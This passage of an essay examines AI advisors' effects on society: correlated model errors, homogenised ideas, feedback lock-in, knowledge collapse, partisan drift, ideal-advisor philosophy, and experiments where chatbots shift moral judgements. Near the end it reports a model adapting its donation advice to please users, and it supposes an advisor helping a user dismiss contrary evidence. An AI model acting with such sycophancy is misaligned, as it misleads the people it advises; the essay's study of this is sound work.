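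Not everyone has to be able to check everything. Airline passengers can't assess the pilot's decisions, but they are safe because other people can. Similarly, a society could rely on a limited number of experts to test AI advisors for everyone, perhaps with the help of other AIs that make different mistakes. But a profession that gives all its beginners' work to AI may run short of people who can supervise the AI, because beginners need that work to become experts. It would be worth keeping some of it for trainees even if an AI could do it faster.

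Experts also can't check everything an advisor does. They can compare its tax advice with the law, but they can't tell whether a message to someone's partner says what the sender feels. Some people who sent messages Claude wrote for them came back regretting it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

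## Would shared AI advisors make people think alike?

Shared AI advisors can make people's ideas and decisions more alike, but there is little evidence so far that they have made people's beliefs more alike in ordinary life. Whether more agreement would be bad depends on how people came to agree.

People may agree because each has looked at good evidence, or because they all copied the same source, like the followers of Goldman's guru. Of the two, only copying loses information, because whatever else each person knew no longer affects the answer.

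### What a crowd loses by copying

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed how much a group can gain when its members judge independently. Suppose 101 people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least 51 people make a mistake on the same question, and on average about 40 do.

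Now suppose all 101 people accept the answers of one AI advisor that is right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because the majority's answer is now always the advisor's. When the advisor is wrong, everyone is wrong and nobody is left to object, whereas nearly half the group usually still had the right answer when the independent majority was wrong.

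A few people can follow the advisor without making the majority less accurate. With five followers and 96 independent voters, the majority would be right nearly 99% of the time, slightly more often than before, because the advisor is accurate enough that giving it extra votes helps. With 20 followers, the figure falls to about 93%. Once 51 people follow the advisor, the others can't change the result.

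The example overstates how accurate a majority would be, because real people read the same newspapers and make many of the same mistakes. It also assumes that people are right more often than not. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and copying the advisor would be a huge improvement. Copying does the most harm when many people each know a little and have learned it from different places. It is also a bigger problem for elections, juries and science than for private decisions, where someone such as a patient worried about a mole just wants the most accurate answer.

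It can be hard to tell whether people agree because of evidence or because they share a mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who took AI advice converged, and that they converged more when the AI stated more facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. This suggests that people were responding to evidence. But they all talked to one of two OpenAI models, so many of them would also have shared any mistake those models made.

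### How similar are the models?

People's mistakes could still partly cancel out if they consulted many AI advisors that made different mistakes. In practice, a few companies supply most of the advice. They train their models on much of the same text and to please users who probably like similar things.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

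These scores are less striking than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Such pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original research passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. But nobody had given people the same requests, so the research can't show that the models are more alike than people are.

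Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, though many people would probably say the same. The answers became more varied when the researchers changed the prompt, which suggests that developers and users can make answers less alike without training a new model.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that, in all five datasets it examined, ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 resembled one another more than people's ideas did, though the size of the difference varied greatly. Both models are now very old.

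Shared mistakes affect accuracy more than shared metaphors do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Condorcet's result did not hold because the models' mistakes were not independent.

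AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. For human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Someone who consulted all three models would therefore have learned little more than someone who consulted one.

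Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. If that continues, people will see fewer errors, but a second chatbot will be less likely to catch those that remain.

### Do people become more alike?

People who use AI to come up with ideas tend to produce more similar ones. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found a small but statistically significant effect. The effect was larger when the task restricted what people could suggest. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that AI help improved each person's work, but that variety across the group declined as more people used it.

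*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the most extreme example. When people invented toys with ChatGPT's help, only 6% of the ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas people had alone. In other research the review describes, 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games played better but increasingly chose similar openings. This convergence may be partly good, because some openings are better than others.

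It is unclear how long such effects last. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* cites an earlier finding that people's work stayed more alike after they lost access to the AI. But when Contractor and Reyes had students write without AI a week after writing with it, the students' essays no longer showed traces of AI text.

Similar essays or toys don't prove that people hold similar beliefs. Two students can have the same chatbot polish their essays and still disagree about carbon capture. Experiments on opinions show that chatbots can change minds, but few measure whether opinions across a population become less varied. Even Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between two groups' average decisions, which can shrink without everyone in the groups becoming more alike.

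Spiro looked for an effect on real forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the AI models would have said, but only because they were moving towards what eventually happened. The spread of the forecasts did not narrow. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were more accurate than those of the models he tested. People who know less about a subject may defer to AI more than these forecasters do.

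### Counting the same evidence twice

A chatbot could also entrench a mistake by learning it from people and then repeating it to them. Suppose many people in a town suspect a new factory is making them ill and say so online. A chatbot trained on their posts tells them the factory is a likely cause. They take this as independent confirmation, although it is partly based on what they wrote. They then post about the factory with more confidence, and the next version of the chatbot is trained on those posts.

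*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how this could leave a whole population confidently wrong. In one version of the model, 100 people keep gathering their own evidence about some quantity. An AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to all of them. They treat the report as new evidence, although it contains their own earlier views.

The outcome depends on how much weight the AI gives to people's beliefs and how much weight people give to the AI's. Suppose 100 people use the AI and both weights are 0.1. One person's evidence reaches the AI at a tenth of its strength, and then reaches each of the 100 people at a tenth of that. Its total weight across the group is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the evidence has in effect been counted once more. If both weights were 0.2, the total would be four times the evidence's original weight, and it would quadruple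 again the next time the evidence passed through the AI.

When the product is above 1, the influence of the earliest evidence, including its random errors, grows much faster than new evidence arrives. People become certain of a false answer even though they keep making accurate observations. When the product is at or below 1, they eventually find the truth. Real people could avoid the false answer by checking facts elsewhere or by trusting the chatbot less as it drew on more people. An AI that had learned from experiments instead of opinions would also add evidence that people had not supplied.

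Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an LLM played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI about four topics, including whether population decline is good. The AI only summarised what the simulated people already believed. On every topic, their views ended up close together near one extreme. But the simulated people never received new evidence, and LLMs may give up an opinion more quickly than people do.

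For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the service switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, only two of six measures showed a significant decline. They could not say what caused the drops, and users may mention fewer concepts without having changed any beliefs.

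How quickly an AI learns from its users also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to with the output of an AI trained on everyone's opinions. If the AI updates too quickly, it mostly repeats opinions that it has already shaped. The economists prove that in this case, no way of weighting the AI's training data reliably improves what people learn across the range of societies studied. If the AI updates slowly enough, at least one weighting does.

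They also compare one AI for everything with separate AIs that each learn from people informed about a particular topic. The separate AIs improve learning in every setting they study, because a mistake about one topic doesn't spread to the others. Replacing them with a single AI makes people less accurate on at least one topic.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how even an AI that gave everyone excellent personal advice could leave a society knowing less. In their model, people may stop finding things out, which would be a problem even if they continued to disagree.

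The model divides knowledge into general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both, and specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People acquire both through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system, and if she posts an explanation, she also helps thousands of strangers. But she gains almost nothing from helping them, so she works only as hard as her own repair justifies. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so people must keep renewing it.

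The AI in the basic model gives specific advice but adds nothing to general knowledge. As its advice improves, people have less reason to make an effort themselves, and less new general knowledge reaches everyone else. The next generation then gets less out of its effort, because specific findings are worth less to people who lack the background to use them, so it makes even less effort.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut back when effort becomes less rewarding, which economists call the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 1, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by 10%. At the model's tipping point, an elasticity of exactly 4, the same fall reduces effort by about a third.

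| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI's specific advice | What happens to general knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | It shrinks as the AI improves, but does not collapse |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | It survives if people start with enough, and otherwise falls to zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | It falls to zero whatever people start with |

The number 4 comes from the case where general knowledge is already scarce. If the stock then halves, people need only about a quarter as much effort to maintain it, but the reward for effort also falls by about 30%. With an elasticity of 2, people put in half as much effort as before, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover, but with an elasticity of 6, they put in only an eighth as much, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

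In the model, more accurate advice helps people up to a point, then harms them more than it helps. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar therefore consider a policy of making the AI's advice less precise. Improving how people share what they learn always helps, and it seems much easier to defend.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has estimated the elasticity that the collapse depends on. It probably varies a lot, because a surgeon has to meet professional standards however good the AI is, while someone choosing a phone can just stop reading reviews.

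Total collapse also depends on the assumption that all new general knowledge comes from people. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also consider a version of the model in which AI makes discoveries too. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. AI can already produce new general knowledge in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. The model therefore seems more worrying for subjects in which people have to collect the evidence, such as how a treatment affects patients or whether a school is good.

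I also question the assumption that specific advice is useless without general knowledge. In the model's collapsed state, the AI's advice is as accurate as ever, but people can't benefit from it. A real patient, though, can benefit from taking the right pill without knowing any pharmacology.

The best-known evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. People were presumably asking a chatbot instead, and a private answer doesn't help the next programmer with the same question. But some of the discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see, such as companies' internal sites. Programmers may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and shared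 what they learned.

### Could groups drift apart instead?

The opposite worry is that people will choose advisors that suit them, so that different groups can hold on to incompatible beliefs indefinitely. Suppose a woman believes that a dam caused last year's flood, and a neighbour shows her rainfall records that suggest otherwise. The records might have started to change her mind, but her AI advisor gives her a plausible reason to distrust them. If it can do that for every new piece of evidence, she may never need to reconsider. This is speculative, since experiments on agreeable chatbots have lasted weeks at most.

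*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI advisors could become more politically different from one another. It draws on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers. If companies train each model on feedback from its own users, the models may become more partisan and attract even more partisan users.

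To test the second step, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair received 90% of its feedback from Democrats and the other 90% from Republicans. The researchers asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The paired models gave different answers to 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model family. The models were small, and the split in feedback was deliberately extreme. With gentler training, the pairs differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions in the two families tested.

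In a further test on one very small model, mixing the two parties' feedback cut the disagreement from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%. A company can therefore largely prevent this kind of drift. But a single chatbot can still divide people by adapting to each user. When the researchers trained one model on feedback labelled by party, it gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions.

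*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that AI also pushes political groups further apart by encouraging agreement within each group, since people mostly discuss politics with their own side.

People are more likely to think alike if most of them use a few general models trained on everyone's feedback. If they choose advisors by their politics, or if companies reward each advisor for pleasing its own users, people are more likely to split into groups with different views. Such splits are also more likely on moral and political questions, where nobody can check an advisor's track record.

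Combining everyone's feedback reduces fragmentation but could make people's mistakes more alike. Using separate advisors for medicine and law would avoid some of that without dividing medical advice along party lines. Some separation between groups can also be useful. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites research in which groups solved problems better when their subgroups were only partly connected, because the subgroups did not all settle on the same early solution.

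### Can AI widen the range of views people meet?

AI can also introduce people to ideas they would not have encountered otherwise. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot that joined group discussions broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI. A chatbot can try to explain the best case for every side of a dispute, and few people have a friend who can do that.

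Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike depends partly on how it helps. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people developed product ideas with an LLM that asked them questions. Their ideas were more varied after the conversation than before. This is probably because questions make people draw on what they already know, which differs from person to person, while suggestions give many people the same starting point.

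A chatbot that disagrees can make people reconsider. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people in which 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. But these changes don't necessarily make opinions more varied. If everyone on each side switched to the other, opinions would be just as varied as before.

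Chatbots may also make political disagreement less hostile. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots presented as belonging to one party or the other. When a chatbot from the opposing party agreed with them, they felt warmer towards that party and thought its members' views were closer to their own. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, they felt less attached to their party. People who dislike their opponents less may be more willing to listen to them, but the experiment didn't measure what people learned from each other.

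Hearing more views helps a crowd only if its members still judge for themselves. If an advisor gave Condorcet's 101 voters new evidence and left them to weigh it, each might become more accurate while still making different mistakes from the others. If it gave them all the same summary of both sides, and the summary left out the strongest argument for one side, they could all vote the wrong way while believing they had heard both sides fairly.

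## Can an AI advisor improve people's values?

Talking with an AI can change people's moral judgements for at least two weeks, but no experiment has shown that it makes those judgements better. Sutskever hoped that people would see the world more correctly and also "become better on the inside", and the second is much harder to test. Researchers can check whether a chatbot corrected someone's belief about the Moon landing by comparing the belief with the facts, but to check whether it corrected someone's view of what children owe their parents, they would first have to know which view is right.

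### What "more correctly" could mean for values

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes or feels. On this view, slavery was wrong even in places where nearly everybody approved of it. People's values can then be mistaken in much the same way as their beliefs about astronomy, and an AI that knew more moral facts could in principle pass them on. But astronomers can test their beliefs by predicting eclipses, and no similar observation will show whether it is wrong to eat meat. So even if realism is true and an AI could be a moral expert, people would still need a reliable way to recognise that it was one.

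Other philosophers think that values depend on people's own attitudes. In the simplest version, something is good for people just because they want it, so an advisor could help them get what they want but could never correct their values. Few philosophers accept this, because people often want things out of ignorance. A student may long to be a surgeon without having thought about the hours or the blood. In more careful versions, people's values are mistaken if they would give them up once they knew the facts, imagined those facts vividly and reasoned clearly. An AI could plausibly help people do all three.

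On both views, correcting factual errors can improve people's values. A voter who supports longer prison sentences only because she thinks they deter burglars should reconsider if they don't, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that an AI with good evidence could persuade her. The views differ about a voter who thinks burglars deserve long sentences whatever the effect on crime. A realist can say that this voter is simply wrong, but someone who thinks values depend on attitudes can say so only if the voter would change her mind after learning and reflecting more.

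### A better-informed version of oneself

Ideal advisor theories try to say what someone would want after learning and reflecting enough. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagined a Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's theory this is why clear fluids are good for him.

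The theory concerns what the advisor wants for Lonnie, which may differ from what the advisor wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a doctor, since he already knows the diagnosis, but he might well want Lonnie to see one. Railton counted this as a form of realism, because there is a fact about what Lonnie-Plus would want and Lonnie can be wrong about it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and he expected fully rational people to agree.

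Roderick Firth had proposed a forerunner in 1952, about right and wrong rather than one person's good. He analysed moral claims in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them at once, has no personal stake, feels no distorting passion and is consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary person.

A chatbot has some of these qualities, since it has read widely and has no personal stake in the user's family affairs, but its moral judgements are often inconsistent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which four models judged the same conflicts told in different ways. Their verdicts often changed with the narrator's point of view, and changed even more with how the researchers asked for a judgement, such as whether the verdict or the explanation had to come first. Whether a chatbot blames someone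 for a quarrel may therefore depend on how they ask about it.

David Sobel made one of the best-known objections to ideal advisor theories in 1994, arguing that no single advisor could have all the knowledge these theories require. To compare two lives, the advisor must know what it is like to live each one, and descriptions are a poor substitute for experience. But experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another properly. Part of growing up Amish may be not knowing what other lives offer, and an advisor who has already lived in a city can't have that experience. He could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but he still might not compare the lives fairly.

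Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A timid woman may be unable to grasp what an explorer loves about danger. To appreciate all the lives open to her, her ideal advisor would have to lose her timidity and every other trait that limits her understanding. The advisor might then be so unlike her that she could reasonably ask why its wishes should matter to her.

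Some of these objections matter less for an AI, because Sobel and Rosati were attacking a definition of a person's good. An advisor can be useful without meeting that definition, just as a doctor can be useful without knowing everything about health. An AI also doesn't need to live as both an explorer and a librarian, because it can draw on what thousands of explorers and librarians have written. But it then has only descriptions, so Sobel's complaint about them applies in full. Rosati's objection becomes stronger, because Lonnie-Plus is at least a version of Lonnie and an AI is not. An AI can only predict what Lonnie would want if he knew everything, and nobody can check the prediction against a fully informed Lonnie.

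### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Even if an AI's moral verdicts were reliable, many philosophers would think it wrong to simply accept them. By contrast, it seems sensible to believe a doctor who says a rash is harmless when there is good reason to trust her. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes a woman called Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to realise that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong and Eleanor believes it, but most people feel that something is missing.

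Hills's explanation is that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. Hills defines moral understanding as a set of abilities: following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving that explanation in your own words, and working out the answer in a similar case. Eleanor would have to ring her friend again if somebody offered her oysters or a leather coat. She couldn't justify herself to her family either. If she turned down a steak, she would do it because of what her friend said, not because of what happens to cattle, so Hills would give her less moral credit for it.

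The best defence of moral deference is that our moral mistakes harm other people. David Enoch made this argument in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). Suppose a hospital manager must decide which patients get scarce beds, and in 100 hard cases she would decide rightly in 70 while a colleague would decide rightly in 90. If she relies on her own judgement, she will treat patients wrongly in 20 more cases. Those patients could fairly object that her moral understanding isn't worth the harm to them. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that people often take moral advice without seeming deficient. For example, someone who suspects that anger is clouding her judgement may sensibly ask a friend whether she was unfair.

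Enoch's argument is convincing if the manager knows that her colleague is right more often than she is. She might know this if they agree about what matters and she tends to overlook things when she is tired. This is much harder to know about an AI, because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to score it against. Hills's worry is easier to address, at least in principle. Eleanor could ask a chatbot why eating meat is wrong, and keep asking until she could explain it to her family. The manager could also defer today, for the patients' sake, and work through the reasons afterwards.

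### Applying people's values or questioning them

Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of AI moral advisor that leave the final decision to the user. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) note that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information. For example, a shopper who cares about hens can't investigate every farm before buying eggs. Their advisor would learn what its user values, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those values. They present it as a version of Firth's ideal observer that works from each user's own principles.

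In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) propose an AI that starts without any set of values. The user gives an answer to a moral question, and the assistant tests it by asking what she means, whether her facts are right and whether her reasons are consistent.

Suppose Ruth once promised her father that he would never have to live in a care home. He now has dementia and has fallen twice in a month, and she has a job and two small children. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would ask her what matters most. She puts her father's safety first and her promise second. The advisor then reads inspection reports, compares costs and looks up how often people in his condition fall at home and in care. It recommends a care home ten minutes away. Its second option is a daytime carer, which would keep the promise but leave him at risk at night.

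Lara and Deckers's assistant would begin by asking Ruth what she thinks she should do. If she said she must keep him at home because she promised, it might ask what he was afraid of when he asked for the promise. It could point out that she says his safety comes first, yet she let him go on cycling after his first fall because he loved it. It would give her the same figures on falls. If it knew she had slept only four hours, it would warn her that this was a bad time to decide. Once she had made up her mind, it would help her carry out the decision.

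Ruth might choose the same care home either way. But after the questions, she would probably be better able to explain her choice to her brother, and better prepared when her mother has to make a similar one. Lara and Deckers's main criticism of the rival proposal is that a user who receives recommendations does too little of the reasoning, so if the machine stopped working, her decisions might be hardly better than before. They also doubt that she would ever question the values she had given it.

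Giubilini and Savulescu anticipate the second point and reply that the advice will sometimes shock people into reconsidering. If a man tells the advisor that he wants to do as much good as possible, it may advise him to give away half his income. He could then decide to give a third, or conclude that he never really held that principle. This seems right about very demanding advice. But Ruth's advice was comfortable, so it would have given her no reason to reconsider.

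Their advisor would also serve bad values as efficiently as good ones. To prevent this, they would have moral experts install basic filters, for example against advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that the advisor would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. They hope it will gradually move people towards more objective moral views and act as an advisor "and perhaps even persuader". At that point it would be doing more than applying the user's own values.

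The objection Lara and Deckers take most seriously is that good judgement doesn't make people act well. Ruth may know she ought to make the phone call and still put it off. They reply that a good argument can change what people care about, that virtual reality could make the consequences of an action more vivid, and that people are prouder of decisions they reached themselves. Lara (2021) later argued in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI could improve on human moral teaching only by strengthening people's capacity to decide for themselves.

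I think a more serious problem is that questions aren't neutral. Asking Ruth what her father feared makes the promise look flexible, while asking how he would feel if he knew she had broken it makes the promise look binding. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring any moral theory, but they don't explain how the algorithms would choose between two such questions. One of their sample questions is whether the user knows that a value of hers is "not a common value", though opposition to slavery was once uncommon too. They also want the assistant to press users for a single principle that makes all their judgements coherent, although some philosophers think morality contains several principles that can't be reduced to one.

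There is little evidence on how well the Socratic approach works. *Trust by Design* (2026) reports a pilot in which people who had a Socratic dialogue with a chatbot that gave no advice rated the experience much more highly than people who had no dialogue. The pilot did not test whether their moral judgement improved.

### How AI advice changes moral judgements

People often like the moral advice that chatbots give. In a 2023 experiment described by Knowledge at Wharton, participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column, 59.6% of the time. Their preference doesn't show that ChatGPT's advice was right.

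Early experiments found that people followed a chatbot's moral advice even when it was arbitrary. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. When they showed participants its advice, the participants' own judgements moved towards it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of participants said the advice hadn't influenced them.

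Giving reasons for moral advice seems to make surprisingly little difference to whether people follow it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that people were no readier to follow ChatGPT's advice when it came with reasons. The same was true when participants thought the advice came from a human moral advisor. The paper suggests that people welcome any advice as an easy way out of a dilemma.

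Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found much the same with everyday choices between helping oneself and helping others. In the first of three experiments, participants considered human advisors more trustworthy but found the AI equally persuasive. In the second, an AI that had just given inappropriate, rambling advice persuaded people about as well as one that had given good advice. In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

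This contrasts with the conspiracy experiments, in which barring the AI from using evidence removed most of its effect. It suggests that reasons may matter less when AI changes people's values than when it changes their factual beliefs. But people usually already know the arguments on both sides of an everyday dilemma, so a recommendation without reasons could sway them by making them reconsider arguments they had set aside, rather than through blind deference. Many people facing a dilemma are also unsure, whereas the conspiracy believers held firm views.

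Longer conversations can have lasting effects. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other was utilitarian, judging actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of these versions.

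In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, while in the other ten a similar act would not. The researchers used people's answers to calculate separate scores for utilitarian and rule-based thinking. Suppose a woman rejects the harmful act in 4 of the ten dilemmas where it does more good, and in 9 of the ten where it doesn't. Her utilitarian score is the difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Her rule-based score is how often she rejects harm when utilitarian thinking doesn't determine her answer, which is 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

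Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Score | Group that scored higher | Gap straight after the conversations | Gap two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based thinking | Rule-based chatbot | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian thinking | Utilitarian chatbot | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but about two-fifths of the gap in rule-based thinking had disappeared. They take the remaining gap as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. That may be so, but people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some could have just remembered their earlier answers.

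A second experiment, with 274 Americans, suggests that the effects can extend to politics. After talking to the rule-based chatbot about dilemmas, people thought more in terms of rules, and this predicted less willingness to vote for all 11 new policies. The policies ranged from abortion rights and compulsory vaccination to gun restrictions and the death penalty, so this doesn't look like a shift to the left or right. Lyu and colleagues think that rule-based thinking made people wary of endorsing any change that might be wrong. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. These results are statistical estimates of an indirect influence, which are weaker evidence than a direct difference in how the groups said they would vote.

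In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and strict ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still present two weeks later. The researchers say the effects grew stronger over that time, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken right after the conversation.

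Because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, regression to the mean could have produced the same pattern. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out. Still, the size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants.

Some people may be easier to sway than others. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, showed 130 people arguments from ChatGPT against their own answers to two dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. About a third reversed their judgement in each dilemma. In the one that involved pushing a man off a bridge, older people with lower cognitive scores were more likely to do so. The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing the arguments, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway.

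An ordinary chatbot not told to promote a moral view may have little effect on people's values. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

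| Advisor | Conversations in which the advisor affirmed the person's choice | Average donation it suggested, if any | Average donation people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87% | £36.70 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | 47% | £35.90 | £28.30 |
| Nobody | – | – | £30.40 |

People found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but the differences in donations could easily be due to chance. The results don't rule out that the AI made people a few pounds less generous. When the researchers asked the AI directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving little more than a third of that. It had apparently adapted to the people it was advising, a milder form of telling people what they want to hear.

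### Improvement or just change?

People have trouble judging changes in their own values, because a change may also have altered the standard they judge by. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss this as the bootstrapping problem. Suppose a man who cares about his friends above almost everything talks with an AI advisor for a year and comes to think that strangers matter just as much. He now gives to charity the money he would once have lent to a friend. He would once have called this disloyal but now considers it fairer, so asking him whether he has improved would only reveal which standard he now holds.

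Giubilini and Savulescu point out that education raises the same problem. They think their advisor has an advantage because people find it easier to assess outside advice than to examine their own dispositions. They admit that this doesn't solve the problem, since the user would be assessing the advice by the same values that produced it. Education has a safeguard that a single advisor lacks, because most children hear from parents, teachers and friends who disagree with one another.

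A person's approval of their new values is very weak evidence that those values are better if the advisor could have led them to the opposite view just as easily. Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots pushed people towards opposite verdicts on the same dilemmas. At most one verdict on each dilemma can be right, yet people in both groups presumably thought their final judgements were sound. Teng and colleagues' chatbot chose its side based only on which side the person was on, so its influence contained no information about what was immoral.

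The evidence that a change in values is an improvement is stronger when the person's earlier self would have accepted the reasons for it. Many people turned against the slave trade after learning what happened on the ships, or after seeing that it violated principles they already professed. Their descendants can call this progress without relying only on modern values, because people at the time also claimed to care about getting the facts right and treating like cases alike. By this test, an advisor would improve Ruth's judgement if it helped her see that her father had feared loneliness more than care homes, but not if it just kept telling her that promises don't matter much.

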